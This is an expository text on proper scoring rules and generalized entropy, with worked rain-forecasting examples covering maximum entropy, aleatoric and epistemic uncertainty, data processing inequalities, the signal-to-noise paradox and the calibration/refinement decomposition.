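So far the judge has had a definite p. Grünwald and Dawid consider a judge who knows only that the right distribution belongs to some set. For example, the judge might know that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.9 but have no view about where in that range it lies.

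You could choose the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set of possible distributions. Or you could follow the maximum entropy principle, associated with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and choose the distribution in the set with the greatest entropy. Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that the two approaches agree for the logarithmic loss and Shannon entropy. Grünwald and Dawid extended this result to other losses, each with its own generalized entropy.

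Under the Brier loss, the entropy p(1 − p) has a maximum of 0.24 in the range, at p = 0.6. If you forecast 0.6, your expected loss is 0.36 − 0.2p, which is at most 0.24 for every p in the range.

| Forecast | Expected loss if p = 0.6 | Expected loss if p = 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.2625 | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

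No forecast can guarantee less than 0.24, because p might be 0.6, and then even the best forecast has an expected loss of 0.24.

The tangents show why this works. If we plot the expected loss of forecast 0.6 against p, we get the tangent to the entropy curve at 0.6. The curve is falling there, so the tangent also falls and never exceeds 0.24 inside the range. The curve peaks at 0.5, where its tangent is flat. If the range had included 0.5, the forecaster would have chosen 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25 for every p. Game theorists call the pair p = 0.6, q = 0.6 a *saddle point* because the forecaster can't reduce the expected loss by changing q, and an opponent can't increase it by choosing another p from the range.

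The set has to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose you know that p is either exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.9. Both have a Brier entropy of 0.09, but forecasting 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.73 if p is 0.9. The lowest expected loss you can guarantee is 0.25, by forecasting 0.5. Adding the mixtures puts p = 0.5 in the set, which raises the greatest entropy to 0.25 too.

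Grünwald and Dawid prove that the greatest entropy equals the lowest worst-case loss that forecasters can get arbitrarily close to, provided that there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, and the set of distributions is convex and closed (it includes its boundary). They add a condition on the available losses to guarantee that some decision achieves this loss. The condition always holds if there are finitely many actions. The logarithmic loss is unbounded, so they prove separate theorems for it, one of which requires, roughly, that the entropy be differentiable at its maximum.

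For a strictly proper loss with a saddle point, stating the distribution of greatest entropy minimizes the worst-case expected loss. Under the zero-one loss, finding that distribution may not tell you which prediction to make. If the probability of rain, p, could be anything from 0 to 1, the entropy is greatest at 0.5, where predicting rain, predicting no rain and tossing a coin are all equally good. But only the coin toss limits the expected loss to one half for every p. Always predicting rain has an expected loss of 1 if p is 0. Grünwald and Dawid remark that finding the maximum entropy distribution is "of no help whatsoever" here.

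The guarantee also applies only to the total loss. Suppose we add 0.6 to every forecaster's loss on rainy days. The divergence stays the same, but the entropy becomes 1.6p − p², which is greatest at p = 0.8. The added loss, which no forecaster can avoid, moves the cautious forecast from 0.6 to 0.8.

One way around this is to minimize the worst-case divergence, the excess over what you would lose if you knew p. Grünwald and Dawid show that their results carry over to this problem. For the Brier loss, the best forecast by this criterion is the midpoint, 0.75, where the divergence is at most 0.15² = 0.0225, with or without the fee. This maximum of 0.0225 is also a dependence. If you thought p was equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, learning which would lower your entropy from 0.1875 to an average of 0.165, a fall of 0.0225, and no other beliefs about p within the range would give a larger fall.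 The logarithmic version of this result is known in information theory as the redundancy-capacity theorem.

Another of their results shows how to improve someone else's forecast. They call it a "Pythagorean" inequality because, for the Brier loss, it resembles Pythagoras's theorem about squared distances. Suppose a colleague forecasts 0.5 and you are sure that p is between 0.6 and 0.9. Moving her forecast to the nearest point in that range, 0.6, lowers the expected Brier loss by at least D(0.6, 0.5) = 0.01, whichever p in the range is right. If p is 0.9, the expected loss falls by 0.07.

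Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticize these methods. They warn that minimax rules have their own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating for generalized entropies just as it does for Shannon's. A forecaster who states 0.6 for the reasons above may not believe 0.6, so a judge should be careful about inferring her beliefs from her forecast. If it rains on 90 percent of such days, a judge who knows that frequency will count a divergence of 0.09 against her.

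### Fitting a forecaster, and scoring only what happened

Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, adds two more constructions that start from a loss. The first measures lengths on the scale of probabilities by using the divergence between neighbouring forecasts. This divergence depends on the curvature of the entropy, so steps are longer where small errors increase the expected loss more. Under the logarithmic loss, the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is about four times as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.51. Apart from a constant factor, the logarithmic version is the Fisher information, which statisticians use to measure how precisely data can determine a parameter.

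The second is an equation for fitting a forecasting formula to data. If the formula has an adjustable parameter θ, we can choose the θ that minimizes the divergence of the formula's distribution from the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of the n observations a weight of 1/n. The entropy of the empirical distribution doesn't depend on θ, so this is the same as minimizing the formula's total loss on the observations. With the logarithmic loss, this is maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models. Every proper loss gives a similar method, and Dawid and Musio note that if the data come from the formula with some θ, the estimate approaches that θ as the data accumulate.

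The choice of loss affects how much bad data can distort an estimate. Suppose we want to estimate the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and someone has typed 200 degrees instead of 20. Under the logarithmic loss, an observation's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the centre, so one typing error can ruin the estimate. Under the continuous version of the Brier loss, that influence falls towards zero far from the centre. The logarithmic loss usually gives more precise estimates when the data are clean. When no θ fits the data exactly, different losses can also lead to different choices of θ, so a formula trained with one loss may be at a disadvantage when graded with another.

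With Steffen Lauritzen and Matthew Parry, Dawid studied locality, the property that set the logarithmic loss apart from the Brier loss in the football example. A loss is *local* if it depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) cites José Bernardo's 1979 result that, with more than two outcomes, the logarithmic loss is essentially the only proper local one. So anyone who thinks forecasters shouldn't gain or lose by their probabilities for things that didn't happen has little choice but to use the logarithmic loss. With two outcomes every loss is local, because either probability determines the other.

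For a continuous quantity such as temperature, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, relax the requirement. They let the loss depend on the forecast's density at the observed value and on a number of its derivatives there. They find new proper losses when the highest derivative has an even order, and none when it has an odd order. The simplest is due to Aapo Hyvärinen. For a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

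S = −1/σ² + (x − μ)²/(2σ⁴),

where x is the observed temperature. A forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2 scores −0.25 if the temperature is 20 and 0.25 if it is 24.

These new losses don't change if we multiply the whole density by a constant. Many models give only relative probabilities, and the constant that makes them add up to 1 can be very hard to compute, so an assessor can use these losses to score models that would take too much computation to score with the logarithmic loss. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) develops a similar theory for discrete outcomes, which covers some existing methods for fitting models of images. However, if a forecast divides its probability between two widely separated ranges of temperature, changing the division multiplies the density in each range by a constant. Hyvärinen's loss hardly changes,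 so it is a poor test of whether the forecaster favoured the right range.

### Rebuilding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance, like the toss of a coin known to be fair. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. For a model with uncertain parameters, the total is usually defined as the Shannon entropy of the model's overall prediction, and the aleatoric part as the average entropy of its prediction given the parameters. The epistemic part is the difference between them, which in Dawid's terms is the dependence of the outcome on the parameters under the logarithmic loss.

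*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different things. In particular, people treat the epistemic part as the uncertainty that more data would remove. For example, a model that has seen no tosses of a coin might regard every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It predicts heads with probability 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 0.693. If the probability were known, the entropy would be 0.5 on average, which leaves 0.193 as epistemic. But if the coin is in fact fair, the model will still predict about 0.5 after a million tosses, with an entropy of about 0.693, so the extra data will have removed almost no uncertainty. The 0.193 was only the model's estimate of the reduction, and it was much too high.

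Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations with a fair coin and with a bell-shaped distribution, using between 1 and 1,000 observations. They found that the epistemic formula could be a poor estimate of how much the entropy of predictions falls in the long run. It was closer to the information that the next observation would provide about the model's parameters. They suggest that this is why the formula works well for choosing which data to collect next, where only the next few observations matter.

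Their alternative starts from Dawid's 1998 report and a 1962 paper by Morris DeGroot. You first specify the decision and its loss, which gives a generalized entropy for the model's present prediction. Then you ask how far that entropy would fall, on average, if the model learned from more data. The average fall after unlimited data is the reducible part of the entropy, and the rest is irreducible. Both parts depend on the loss, the learning method and the plan for collecting data. The model's entropy is separate from its performance, which is a cross-entropy under probabilities other than the model's own, so a model can have low entropy and still perform badly.

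They concede that we can almost never compute the entropy after unlimited data, and they advise people to pay less attention to the split and instead estimate the gain from a realistic amount of data. This advice is sensible, but it leaves their replacement for the two old categories mostly theoretical.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, keep the old categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but change the loss. For any proper loss, they define the aleatoric part as the average entropy when the true distribution is known, and the epistemic part as the average divergence of the model's overall prediction from that distribution. The best loss in their experiments depended on the task. When a model could decline to answer, measuring uncertainty with the loss used to grade the answers worked best. Logarithmic loss worked best for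 detecting inputs unlike the training data, and zero-one loss for choosing which examples to label. These results support Dawid's view that the decision should determine the entropy, but they don't show that the epistemic part measures the uncertainty more data would remove.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty is not, in general, the same as reducible uncertainty. In Young's example, all the training data come from the first of two regions, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In the second region every label is the same, set by a single earlier coin toss that nobody saw. Under the usual formula, all the uncertainty about the second region counts as epistemic, because anyone who knew the result of that toss would have none. Yet no amount of data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, while one label from the second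 region removes it.

The example is a problem for anyone who defines epistemic uncertainty both by the formula and as the part that more training data would remove, as Hofman and colleagues come close to doing. It is less of a problem for Bickford Smith and colleagues, because their definition includes the plan for collecting data. Under it, the uncertainty is irreducible if you keep sampling the first region and reducible if you sample the second. But "irreducible" then no longer means "due to chance", which is what many people wanted "aleatoric" to mean.

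Young also shows that new data can increase the epistemic part. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and you want to predict the second coin. Knowing the first wouldn't help, so relative to the first coin all your uncertainty is aleatoric. Then someone tells you only that the coins match. Now knowing the first coin would tell you the second, so all your uncertainty is epistemic. Your entropy for the second coin is 0.693 before and after the news, and that coin's dependence on the news is zero.

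## The observer's posterior and the inequalities that follow

So far the judge has had one probability for one event. But a forecaster makes many forecasts from different evidence, and the judge's own probability of rain also changes from day to day. To work out the average loss she expects for the forecaster, she needs to know how often each kind of evidence occurs and how likely it makes rain.

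### An observer with a model of the cases

Brümmer gives this job to an *observer*. The observer and the forecaster start from the same prior π for rain. For every possible piece of evidence x, the observer also has a probability P(x|rain) of seeing x before a rainy day and a probability P(x|dry) of seeing it before a dry one. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's posterior for rain:

p_x = π P(x|rain) / (π P(x|rain) + (1 − π) P(x|dry)).

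The forecaster sees the same evidence and states q_x. She doesn't need a model of the evidence, because Brümmer wanted to cover speech recognizers that turn a recording directly into a probability without assigning a probability to the recording itself. He treats the prior as given because it limits how much anyone can learn from the evidence. For example, if you are already certain it will rain, looking at the evening sky can't change your forecast.

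Suppose an observer distinguishes four equally likely types of evening weather, which she believes lead to rain with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Her prior for rain is the average, 0.5.

| Evening | How often | How often before rain | How often before a dry day | Posterior for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Cloudy | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Hazy | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
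| Clear | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

### Two ways to count the expected loss

The observer can start from the outcome. She takes the probability of rain, averages the forecaster's loss over the evenings that come before rain, and does the same for dry days:

Expected loss = π Σ P(x|rain) S(q_x,1) + (1 − π) Σ P(x|dry) S(q_x,0),

where each sum runs over all the possible evidence x.

She can also start from the evidence. Let P(x) be the overall probability of seeing x, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. The probability of seeing x and then rain is the same whichever we consider first, so π P(x|rain) = P(x) p_x. Likewise, (1 − π) P(x|dry) = P(x)(1 − p_x). Putting these into the sum gives

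Expected loss = Σ P(x) [p_x S(q_x,1) + (1 − p_x) S(q_x,0)] = Σ P(x) H(p_x,q_x).

The bracket is the generalized cross-entropy for a single case. The forecaster's expected loss is therefore E[H(p_x,q_x)], the cross-entropy between the observer's posterior p_x and the forecaster's posterior q_x, averaged over the evidence.

Suppose a forecaster can't tell stormy evenings from cloudy ones, or hazy from clear. She forecasts a 0.8 chance of rain after a stormy or cloudy evening and 0.2 after a hazy or clear one. Before a rainy day, she says 0.8 with probability 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8, so her expected Brier loss on rainy days is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. By symmetry, it is also 0.16 on dry days. Grouped by evening, her cross-entropy is 0.10 after stormy and clear evenings and 0.22 after cloudy and hazy ones, which also averages 0.16.

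Brümmer uses both forms. Starting from the evidence is better for proofs, but starting from the outcome gives a practical method, because a tester can sort recorded cases by outcome and average the losses.

### The observer expects her own posterior to do best

For a proper loss, H(p_x,q_x) ≥ H(p_x) in every case. Averaging over the cases gives

E[H(p_x,q_x)] ≥ E[H(p_x)].

The right-hand side is the *posterior entropy*, which is the loss the observer expects if she makes the forecasts herself. The gap between the two sides is the average divergence, E[D(p_x,q_x)]. In the example, the Brier entropies after the four types of evening are 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, so the posterior entropy is 0.15. The forecaster who says 0.8 or 0.2 is always 0.1 away from the observer's posterior, so the average divergence is 0.01. Adding this to the posterior entropy gives the 0.16 we found above.

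If the loss is strictly proper, a forecaster's expected loss equals the posterior entropy only if the forecaster states the observer's posterior in every case that the observer thinks possible. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove this for real-valued outcomes and very general kinds of evidence. Waghmare and Ziegel give a converse, that only proper losses make the posterior entropy a lower bound on expected loss for every joint distribution of evidence and outcomes. This follows because, when the evidence is always the same, the bound is the definition of a proper loss.

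The inequality assumes that the forecaster has no evidence the observer lacks. Suppose the observer can distinguish only the pairs, while the forecaster can distinguish all four types and states the posteriors in the table. Under the observer's model, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.15 and her own is 0.16. She should then update on the forecast. After that, she again expects nobody to do better than her unless they have other evidence she lacks.

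### Whose probabilities are these?

A second observer with a different model will have different expectations. Suppose he thinks the evening sky is a weaker guide to rain, and gives rain probability 0.6 after a stormy or cloudy evening and 0.4 after a hazy or clear one.

| Forecasts | Brier loss the first observer expects | Brier loss the second observer expects |
|---|---|---|
| First observer's posteriors | 0.15 | 0.29 |
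| Second observer's posteriors | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each observer expects to do best, and the second expects the first to do worse than the base rate. The inequality holds for both, so we can't use it to tell which one is right.

Brümmer accepts this consequence. He puts "true" in quotation marks when he writes about true probabilities, "because there is no such thing". The proofs use only the rules of probability and the fact that the loss is proper, so they hold even if the observer's model is wrong.

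Statisticians more often assume that the recorded cases are independent draws from an unknown real distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel, for example, write about a data distribution and a "true model". The best forecast is then the real distribution of the outcome given the evidence, and the true model has the lowest average loss in the long run. The algebra is the same, with the real distribution in place of the observer's. But the inequality now describes long-run averages instead of one person's expectations, which is a much stronger claim if there really is such a distribution.

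Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that there is no real data-generating distribution, at least for predictions about people. Frequencies in the whole population don't define a unique one, because they depend on which years and places we count. They trained models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, using either one year of data or four. For about 10 percent of people in the following year's data, the two models' predictions differed by at least 10 percent, although the models were about equally accurate. Population frequencies can also be poor targets. Suppose only three people in a population of millions share a very favourable credit profile, and two of them happen to default. A lender wouldn't want to predict a default probability of 2/3 for that profile.

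They concede that a real distribution can be a useful idealization for dice and roulette wheels, but they don't think we need one to explain why learning from data works. They prove a version of a standard result in learning theory by counting the ways to draw a sample from a finite population. In the vast majority of large samples, a model's error rate is close to its error rate in the whole population.

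This result removes the unknown distribution, but it doesn't show that the sample we drew is typical. To conclude that it probably is, we have to assign probabilities to the possible draws, which Höltgen and Williamson call an additional assumption. The observer makes assumptions of this kind too, but states them as her own. Brümmer's version seems better to me on this point, or at least more transparent, although it gives us no reason to trust any particular observer.

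### Evidence lowers the entropy on average

Before seeing the evidence, the observer's entropy is H(π). The posterior entropy can't be higher:

E[H(p_x)] ≤ H(π).

The proof starts from the fact that the posteriors average to the prior. Since P(x) p_x = π P(x|rain), and the probabilities P(x|rain) add up to 1, the sum of P(x) p_x over all the evidence is π. The entropy is concave, and Jensen's inequality tells us that the average of a concave function over several points is at most its value at the average point. So

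E[H(p_x)] ≤ H(E[p_x]) = H(π).

Brümmer takes this proof from Dawid's 1998 report.

We can also find the size of the fall. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always says π has an expected loss of H(π). Her expected loss is also the posterior entropy plus her average divergence from the observer, so

H(π) − E[H(p_x)] = E[D(p_x,π)].

In the example, the squared distances of the four posteriors from 0.5 are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. Their average is 0.10, which equals the fall from 0.25 to 0.15.

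This fall is the *generalized mutual information* between the evidence and the outcome. It is Dawid's dependence function, with the evidence as what you are about to learn. If a certain and correct forecast has a loss of zero, the mutual information lies between 0 and H(π), so evidence can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. *On the Structure of Information* treats entropy as a case of information, namely the fall in risk when the evidence determines the outcome.

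Some reasonable measures of information are not differences between two entropies. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) requires only that a measure be a real number, that it be zero for an uninformative experiment, and that it never rank an experiment below another whose results we could simulate from it. Measures based on worst-case rather than average risk can meet these conditions, but they aren't average reductions in entropy.

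### Processing the evidence can't add to it

Forecasters rarely work with raw evidence. They summarize it first, for example by reducing a satellite picture to the percentage of cloud cover. Let t be a summary that we can compute from x, and let p_t be the observer's posterior if she sees only t. The *data processing inequality* is

E[H(p_x)] ≤ E[H(p_t)].

Many x may have the same summary t. Anyone who knows x gains nothing from also knowing t, so p_t is the average of the posteriors p_x over the cases with that summary. By Jensen's inequality, the average of H(p_x) over those cases is at most H(p_t). Averaging over all summaries then gives the result. This proof also comes from Dawid's report.

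*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) gives the exact amount lost as the average divergence E[D(p_x,p_t)]. If we merge the evenings into two pairs, the posteriors become 0.8 and 0.2. Each differs by 0.1 from the posteriors it replaces, so the Brier entropy rises by 0.1² = 0.01.

| What the observer can tell apart | Brier | Logarithmic | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
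| All four types | 0.15 | 0.468 | 0.20 |
| Stormy or cloudy from hazy or clear | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| Stormy or clear from cloudy or hazy | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Two of these summaries divide the evenings into two groups, but one keeps nearly all the information and the other keeps none. If the observer knows that the evening was stormy or clear but not which, her posterior is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which equals the prior.

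Merging the evenings into the better pairs doesn't change the zero-one entropy, because the observer predicts rain after both stormy and cloudy evenings anyway. It does affect the umbrella user from earlier, who takes an umbrella when her probability of rain is above 0.25. She would take it after a hazy evening and leave it at home after a clear one. If she can't tell them apart, her probability of rain is 0.2 after both, so she leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet more often. With the adjusted costs, her entropy rises from 0.35 to 0.40.

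Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, has a shorter proof that needs no concavity. Anyone who has x can compute t and then do whatever they would have done with t alone. So every strategy available with t is also available with x, and adding strategies can't make the best one worse. The same argument applies if someone adds random noise to the evidence instead of summarizing it. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) also proves the inequality for any loss, and points out that the fall from prior to posterior entropy is a special case, because a summary unrelated to the weather leaves you with the prior.

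Van Rooyen's argument still holds when some strategies are forbidden, as long as the rule depends only on how the final actions relate to the facts. For example, a fairness rule called equalized odds requires a decision-maker to have the same error rates in two groups of people. Suppose half of each group has some condition. One test for it is wrong for 10 percent of people in both groups. Another is never wrong in one group and wrong for 20 percent of the other, and its user doesn't know who belongs to which group. If the groups are equally large, both tests have a zero-one entropy of 0.1. Under equalized odds, the first test is as useful as before. But any use of the second test's results would produce unequal error rates, so the user has to ignore them and her expected loss rises to 0.5. Adding noise to either test still can't lower her expected loss.

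### The posterior as the shortest complete summary

We call a summary *sufficient* if it gives the same posterior as the full evidence in every case and for every prior. For a strictly proper loss, the data processing inequality is an equality only if p_t = p_x in every possible case. Holzmann and Eulert express this condition as independence between the outcome and the rest of the evidence once the summary is known.

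The posterior is itself a sufficient summary. If you know only that the full evidence would lead you to believe 0.9, you should believe 0.9. This also works for other priors, because Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

p_x / (1 − p_x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x|rain) / P(x|dry)].

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which doesn't depend on the prior. For a stormy evening it is 0.45/0.05 = 9. If the prior isn't 0 or 1, anyone who knows it and the posterior can recover the ratio and apply it to a different prior. In a drier town where it rains on 20 percent of days, the prior odds are 0.25. If the ratio is still 9, the posterior odds are 2.25, and the probability of rain after a stormy evening is 0.69.

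The posterior is also *minimal*, meaning we can compute it from any other sufficient summary. If t is sufficient, then p_x = p_t, which depends only on t. Suppose the observer records the type of evening and the day of the week, and thinks the day is irrelevant. Then the full record and the type of evening alone are both sufficient. The posterior leaves out the day, and it also merges any two types of evening that have the same probability of rain. For an observer who thinks the day matters, the type of evening alone would not be sufficient.

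Brümmer uses this to explain why we should process evidence at all, given that processing can lose information but never create it. He argues that a decision requires a posterior, and nobody can read one directly off a recording of speech. The posterior is the most processed form of the relevant information, because any further processing either loses some of it or just relabels it.

We can extend the idea of sufficiency to two unrelated sources of evidence. In the early 1950s David Blackwell called one experiment sufficient for another if we could simulate the second's results using the first's results and some random numbers. Blackwell, Sherman and Stein proved a theorem, reviewed by Ginebra, that the first experiment is sufficient for the second exactly when it is at least as good for every decision problem. Equivalently, the first experiment's posteriors are more spread out around the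 prior by every convex measure of spread.

Often neither source is sufficient for the other. For example, a radar might settle the question of rain on 40 percent of days and be useless on the rest. Its Brier entropy is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, lower than the 0.16 for someone who can tell the two pairs of evenings apart. But its zero-one entropy is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, higher than that person's 0.20. Whether you should prefer the radar therefore depends on the decision you are using it to make.

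### Forecasters who misread the evidence

The inequalities for priors and summaries compare ideal readings of the evidence, in which the observer always states her own posterior. They don't guarantee that an actual forecaster will beat the base rate. Combining the results above, her expected loss is

E[H(p_x,q_x)] = H(π) − (mutual information) + E[D(p_x,q_x)].

So the observer expects a forecaster to beat the base rate only if her average divergence is smaller than the mutual information, which is 0.10 in the Brier example. Suppose a forecaster recognizes all four types of evening and states the observer's posterior after stormy and clear ones, but says 0.2 after cloudy evenings and 0.8 after hazy ones. Her divergence is 0 half the time and 0.25 the other half, so it averages 0.125. Her expected loss is 0.275, so she would do better to say 0.5 every day. The forecaster who can only tell the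 pairs apart has less information but a lower expected loss, 0.16.

A forecaster does even worse if she mixes up rain and dry and reports 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Her expected Brier loss is 0.55. Her forecasts still contain all the information in the evidence, because a listener can recover the posteriors by subtracting each forecast from 1. The calibration loss is the part of a loss that such a correction would remove.

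Bröcker also concludes that if two forecasters don't state the correct conditional probabilities, we can't tell in advance which will have the lower loss, even if one's forecasts are sufficient for the other's. Holzmann and Eulert likewise limit their theorem about larger information sets to what they call ideal forecasts. Their main application is value at risk, a level that a bank's losses should exceed only rarely, such as one day in a hundred. More information improves the ideal forecast of this level or leaves it unchanged, but a bank that estimates a complicated model badly has no such guarantee.

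Processing data can even make it more informative to a person with imperfect knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives an example in which the probability of an event depends on how far a measurement is above or below its mean. Someone who doesn't know the mean can't make full use of the raw measurement. If a colleague subtracts the mean, that person learns more from the result, even though it is a function of the same measurement. The data processing inequality seems to fail here because the colleague used the mean, which the person didn't know. For an observer who knows the mean, the raw and processed measurements are equally informative.

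All the inequalities also hold only in expectation, so the observer can still do worse on a particular day. If a dry day follows a stormy evening, her forecast of 0.9 for rain has a Brier loss of 0.81, while someone who always says 0.5 loses 0.25. She expects to do better over many days, but she may not if her model is wrong. Brümmer's practical method therefore gives the observer's role to an evaluator who has only a database of recorded cases.

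### A recent use: the signal-to-noise ratio

Climate scientists often run a model many times from slightly different starting points and treat the collection of results, called an *ensemble*, as a probability forecast. In some seasonal forecasts, the ensemble's mean seems to correlate better with the real climate than with the individual members. This is known as the signal-to-noise paradox, because the model appears to predict reality better than it predicts its own runs.

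The usual test is the *ratio of predictable components*. It divides the correlation between the ensemble mean and the actual outcome by the correlation between the ensemble mean and an outcome drawn at random from the forecast. A ratio above 1 is anomalous. The test works only for outcomes that are single numbers, so it doesn't apply to forecasts of categories such as rain or no rain.

Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, replace the correlations with generalized entropies. Their *self-skill score* is the average entropy of the forecasts divided by the entropy of the average forecast:

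SSS(q) = E[H(q)] / H(E[q]).

This treats the forecaster as an observer of her own forecasts, with each forecast as a posterior and the average forecast as the prior. The score is the share of the prior entropy that she expects to remain, so a lower score means that she expects to be more skilful. They then work out the same score for the *recalibrated* forecasts r, which are the probabilities of the outcome given what she said. Their new measure is the ratio of the two:

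RSS = SSS(q) / SSS(r).

A ratio above 1 means that someone who reads the forecasts correctly can remove a larger share of the uncertainty than the forecaster expects to.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 chance of rain on half of all days and 0.4 on the other half, and it rains on 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Under the Brier loss, her self-skill score is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, and the recalibrated score is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The ratio of the first score to the second is 1.5, which is above 1 because her forecasts are too close to 0.5. The forecaster in the 100-day record said 0.8 and 0.2 when the frequencies were 0.6 and 0.4, so the two scores are swapped and the ratio is 0.67.

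Bröcker and Bach prove that the old and new tests classify the same cases as anomalous if the loss is the squared error of the forecast's mean, the outcomes and the forecasts both average zero, and the best correction of the forecast mean is a straight-line function of it. Then the square of the old ratio is (1 − SSS(r)) / (1 − SSS(q)). This is the ratio of the shares of uncertainty that the forecasts remove, while the new ratio uses the shares that remain. The old and new ratios therefore usually differ, even though they are above 1 in the same cases.

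They tested the measure on artificial data with 100 forecasts, each an ensemble of 25 members. They scored forecasts of whether the outcome was above zero with the logarithmic loss, and forecasts of the outcome itself with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). The CRPS adds up the Brier losses for the events "the outcome is at most z" over every value of z. They also applied the measure to forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, an index of pressure patterns over the North Atlantic, for the winters of 1981 to 2009. The ranges in the table cover the middle 95 percent of results from resampling the data.

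| Data | Old ratio | RSS with CRPS | RSS with logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, normal | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.11) | 0.99 (0.90 to 1.10) | 0.89 (0.83 to 1.04) |
| Artificial, anomalous | 1.54 (1.20 to 1.82) | 1.17 (1.08 to 1.29) | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.36) |
| North Atlantic Oscillation | 1.29 (−0.07 to 2.20) | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.20) | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.23) |

All three measures distinguished the anomalous artificial data from the normal data, and none was clearly best. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, every range includes 1, so Bröcker and Bach found no evidence of an anomaly. Because the range for the CRPS ratio is much narrower than the range for the old ratio, they think it gives much clearer evidence that the real index is about as predictable as the ensemble members. That seems too strong, because the CRPS ratio also changes much less when there is an anomaly. It reached only 1.17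 in the artificial data, and the range for the real data extends to 1.20. With so few winters, an anomaly of that size remains possible.

The results also depend on how one estimates the recalibrated forecasts. Bröcker and Bach used simple corrections with two adjustable numbers, and they warn that another method might change whether a forecast looks anomalous. Even a reliable ratio above 1 could arise because the recalibrated forecasts have less entropy than the forecaster's own or because the real climate varies more than her average forecast implies, and one can't tell which from the ratio alone.

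## Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

Suppose the observer never sees the evening sky, and all she knows about tomorrow is the forecaster's number. She can treat that number as evidence, just as she would a barometer reading, and work out her own posterior from it. Let r be her probability of rain given that the forecaster said q:

r = P(rain | forecast q).

If she thinks it rains on 60 percent of the days when the forecaster says 0.8, then r is 0.6 for that forecast. A forecaster is *calibrated* if r = q for every forecast q, so it rains on 80 percent of the days when the forecast is 0.8.

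### Deriving the split

Consider only the days when the forecaster says q. According to the observer, rain follows with probability r, so the expected loss on those days is r S(q,1) + (1 − r) S(q,0). This is the cross-entropy H(r,q), which equals H(r) + D(r,q). Averaging over all the forecasts gives

Expected loss = E[H(r)] + E[D(r,q)].

The first term is the *refinement loss* and the second is the *calibration loss*. The refinement loss is the expected loss of someone who interprets the forecasts as well as possible. It depends only on how the forecaster sorts the days into groups, so it would be the same if she wrote "A" instead of 0.8 and "B" instead of 0.2. The calibration loss depends on the numbers she attaches to the groups, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only if she is calibrated.

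Recalibration replaces each q with some function g(q). The expected loss is then E[H(r)] + E[D(r,g(q))], so the best choice is g(q) = r, which removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss unchanged.

### The 100 days again

We can split the losses in the 100-day record, using its frequencies as the observer's probabilities. It rained on 60 percent of the days when the forecaster said 0.8. The Brier entropy of 0.6 is 0.24, and the divergence is (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The entropy and divergence are the same for the days when she said 0.2.

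| Loss | Total | Refinement | Calibration | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic | 0.778 | 0.673 | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| Zero-one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

This explains why she does worse than the base rate on the Brier loss. The information in her forecasts reduces the loss by 0.01, but their miscalibration adds 0.04, so taking them at face value gives a loss 0.03 higher than using the base rate. On the logarithmic loss, the reduction is 0.020 and the addition is 0.105.

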